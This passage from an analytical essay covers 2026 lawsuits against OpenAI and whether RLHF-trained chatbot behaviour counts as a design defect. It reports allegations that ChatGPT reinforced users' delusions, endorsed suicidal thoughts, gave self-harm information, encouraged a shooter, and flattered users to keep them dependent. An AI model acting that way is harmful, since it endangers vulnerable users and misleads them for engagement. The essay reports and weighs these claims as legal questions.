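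In February 2026, the California Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve such cases. The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine's among them. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves.

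Other plaintiffs were not users. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI over harassment by her former boyfriend, saying ChatGPT had fed his delusions. The same month, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. He refused on procedural grounds, because the cases in state court would not resolve all of the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not rule on whether OpenAI was to blame.

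In a Florida suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A widow whose husband died in the shooting has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

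More suits followed in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, says that ChatGPT led Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, into months of philosophical conversation that convinced him death was freedom, and that two adults developed psychosis after months of using the chatbot. These are one side's accounts, and the plaintiffs will also have to prove that the person would not have come to harm without the chatbot, which is difficult when the only full record is a chat log.

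### The states

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Stan describes an 83-page complaint alleging that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable.

Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, each in their own state's courts. They represent Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints, which the same outside lawyers worked on. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of assuring people without good grounds, especially parents, that its products were safe. They also object to how it collects children's data.

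The states cite sycophancy, along with the chatbot's imitation of human emotion, as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent. OpenAI says in its published account of the GPT-4o update that the sycophancy was an unintended effect of several changes to the training. But the states may not need to prove intent. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers without good reason to think so, that could be deceptive whatever caused the sycophancy.

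Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to KSBY News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). All of these complaints contain allegations, which OpenAI can contest.

### What safety training is worth in court

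*Walters* is good evidence that documented safety training can help a defendant. Quinn Emanuel read the ruling as a sign that developers with strong safeguards and clear warnings may defeat defamation claims. A commentator for AEI, a Washington think tank, approves of the result because it gives companies a reason to work as hard as they can to reduce falsehoods.

The protection probably weakens as RLHF spreads. Courts judge negligence partly by what others in the same business do, and Goldman points out that OpenAI is dominant enough to more or less set the standard it has to meet. In 2022, a company that used RLHF could say it was doing more than most. Now that nearly all its competitors train on human preferences in some form, doing the same shows only that a company is not unusually careless, and a company that left such training out would have to explain why.

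A company cannot defeat every kind of claim by showing that it took care. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff can win by showing that the chatbot was defective, even if its maker was careful. Advertising safety work can even help the states' claims, because it gives prosecutors more statements to compare with what happened. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states hold OpenAI's safety measures and promises against it, including an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

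Training records can also hurt a developer in court. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed that it had released the GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts, but a plaintiff's lawyer could use that disclosure against the company.

### Is a trained manner a design choice?

If GPT-3 insulted somebody in 2020, OpenAI could fairly say that it had trained the model to predict web text and that some web text is insulting. RLHF makes this excuse much less convincing, because the company writes the labelers' instructions, picks the reward signals and decides how much each one counts. If the chatbot agrees with everything its users tell it, a plaintiff can point to particular decisions the company made.

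Plaintiffs already challenge how chatbots are designed. The woman who sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend's harassment alleges that the company "designed GPT-4o to never say no", according to the complaint quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026). This strategy is sensible because, as Quinn Emanuel observes, a claim is more likely to get past the early stages the more closely it challenges a system's design or safety features.

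The same decisions weaken a defense under Section 230. Crowell & Moring advises companies that want to keep their immunity to avoid prompts, rewrites and defaults that steer outputs based on their content. RLHF steers every reply this way, so a company could hardly follow the advice and still sell a modern chatbot. But even a base model composes new sentences and might not have had immunity either, so RLHF may have weakened the defense less than it seems.

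The GPT-4o update may be the clearest case for a plaintiff. OpenAI restored the previous version within days, so someone harmed by the flattering version could argue that a safer design existed and that OpenAI had already been selling it.

OpenAI could reply that sycophancy was an unintended side effect. That is probably true, and it would matter if a plaintiff had to prove malice. It matters less in a design defect claim. A carmaker can be liable for where it put a fuel tank even if it never intended the tank to catch fire.

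Companies would not necessarily have been legally safer selling base models, since releasing a model without RLHF is also a decision. GPT-3 told a mock patient to kill himself in Nabla's test, and a company that put such a model in front of real patients would have had great difficulty defending itself in court. RLHF seems to have changed what people sue over more than whether they can sue. Walters sued over one falsehood that apparently never recurred, while the plaintiffs in San Francisco are suing over a manner that they say runs through thousands of conversations. A pattern like that gives many plaintiffs the same argument and evidence, which makes it much easier to combine their cases.

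No ruling described here holds that the manner a chatbot learns in training is a defect. Plaintiffs who argue that it is have a good chance of reaching a jury, but they would still have to persuade the jury.

### A lower rate and a larger total

Did RLHF at least reduce the number of people with something to sue over? That depends on how many people use the chatbot as well as on how often it fails. In this comparison, all the numbers are invented:

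| | Small early chatbot | Mass-market chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per day | 10,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Share that do serious harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Harmful conversations per day | 10 | 1,000 |

The second chatbot is a thousand times safer per conversation, but it has 100,000 times as many conversations, so it does a hundred times as much harm overall. If better training made it popular, that training increased the total harm even though it reduced the harm per conversation.

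The business can still be far healthier. Suppose that one harmful conversation in a thousand leads to a successful claim, that the average claim costs $1 million, and that each conversation brings in one cent. The small chatbot earns $100 a day and loses an average of $10,000 a day to claims. The large one earns $10 million a day and loses an average of $1 million. Its maker would pay 365 claims a year and still keep nine-tenths of its revenue before other costs.

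I.e., for a chatbot with a failure rate of $r$, an average cost of $c$ per failure and revenue of $v$ per conversation, the maker comes out ahead on failures when

$$v > r c,$$

and the number of conversations cancels out. This is the best case for saying that RLHF helped with liability. It may have brought $rc$ below $v$ without making lawsuits rare.

But the formula assumes that $c$ stays the same as the chatbot grows, when it probably rises. A company with billions in revenue attracts better plaintiffs' lawyers and more attorneys general than a startup does. Juries can add punitive damages, and states can seek a penalty for each violation. A judge might also order the company to change the product, which could cost more than any award.

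### Selling before the law was settled

Cason and Conway issued their rulings within two days of each other in May 2025, when ChatGPT had been on the market for two and a half years. Companies had spent that time selling chatbots without knowing whether Section 230 covered them, whether their output counted as speech, or what a reasonable developer had to do. Chatbots could therefore succeed commercially without legal certainty, which RLHF can't have provided.

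One reason is that subscriptions bring in money every month, while a lawsuit can take years to reach a verdict. Once ChatGPT was out, its competitors also had to weigh an uncertain legal bill against almost certainly losing customers. Warnings and terms of use may have reassured them too, and in *Walters* the warnings helped OpenAI.

Stan compares the suits against OpenAI to those against tobacco companies in the 1990s, when almost every state sued and the settlements cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The comparison has limits, because smoking harms people through ordinary use and its link to disease is well established, whereas most conversations with a chatbot hurt nobody and its part in a suicide is hard to prove. Still, cigarettes had been extremely profitable for decades before those suits, so strong sales don't show that a product's legal risks are under control.

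A 2026 White House framework recommends that states not hold AI developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. If lawmakers adopted this recommendation, it might protect OpenAI in a case like the Florida State shooting. It would offer much less protection in a case like Raine's, where the person who died was the user and nobody else had misused the chatbot.
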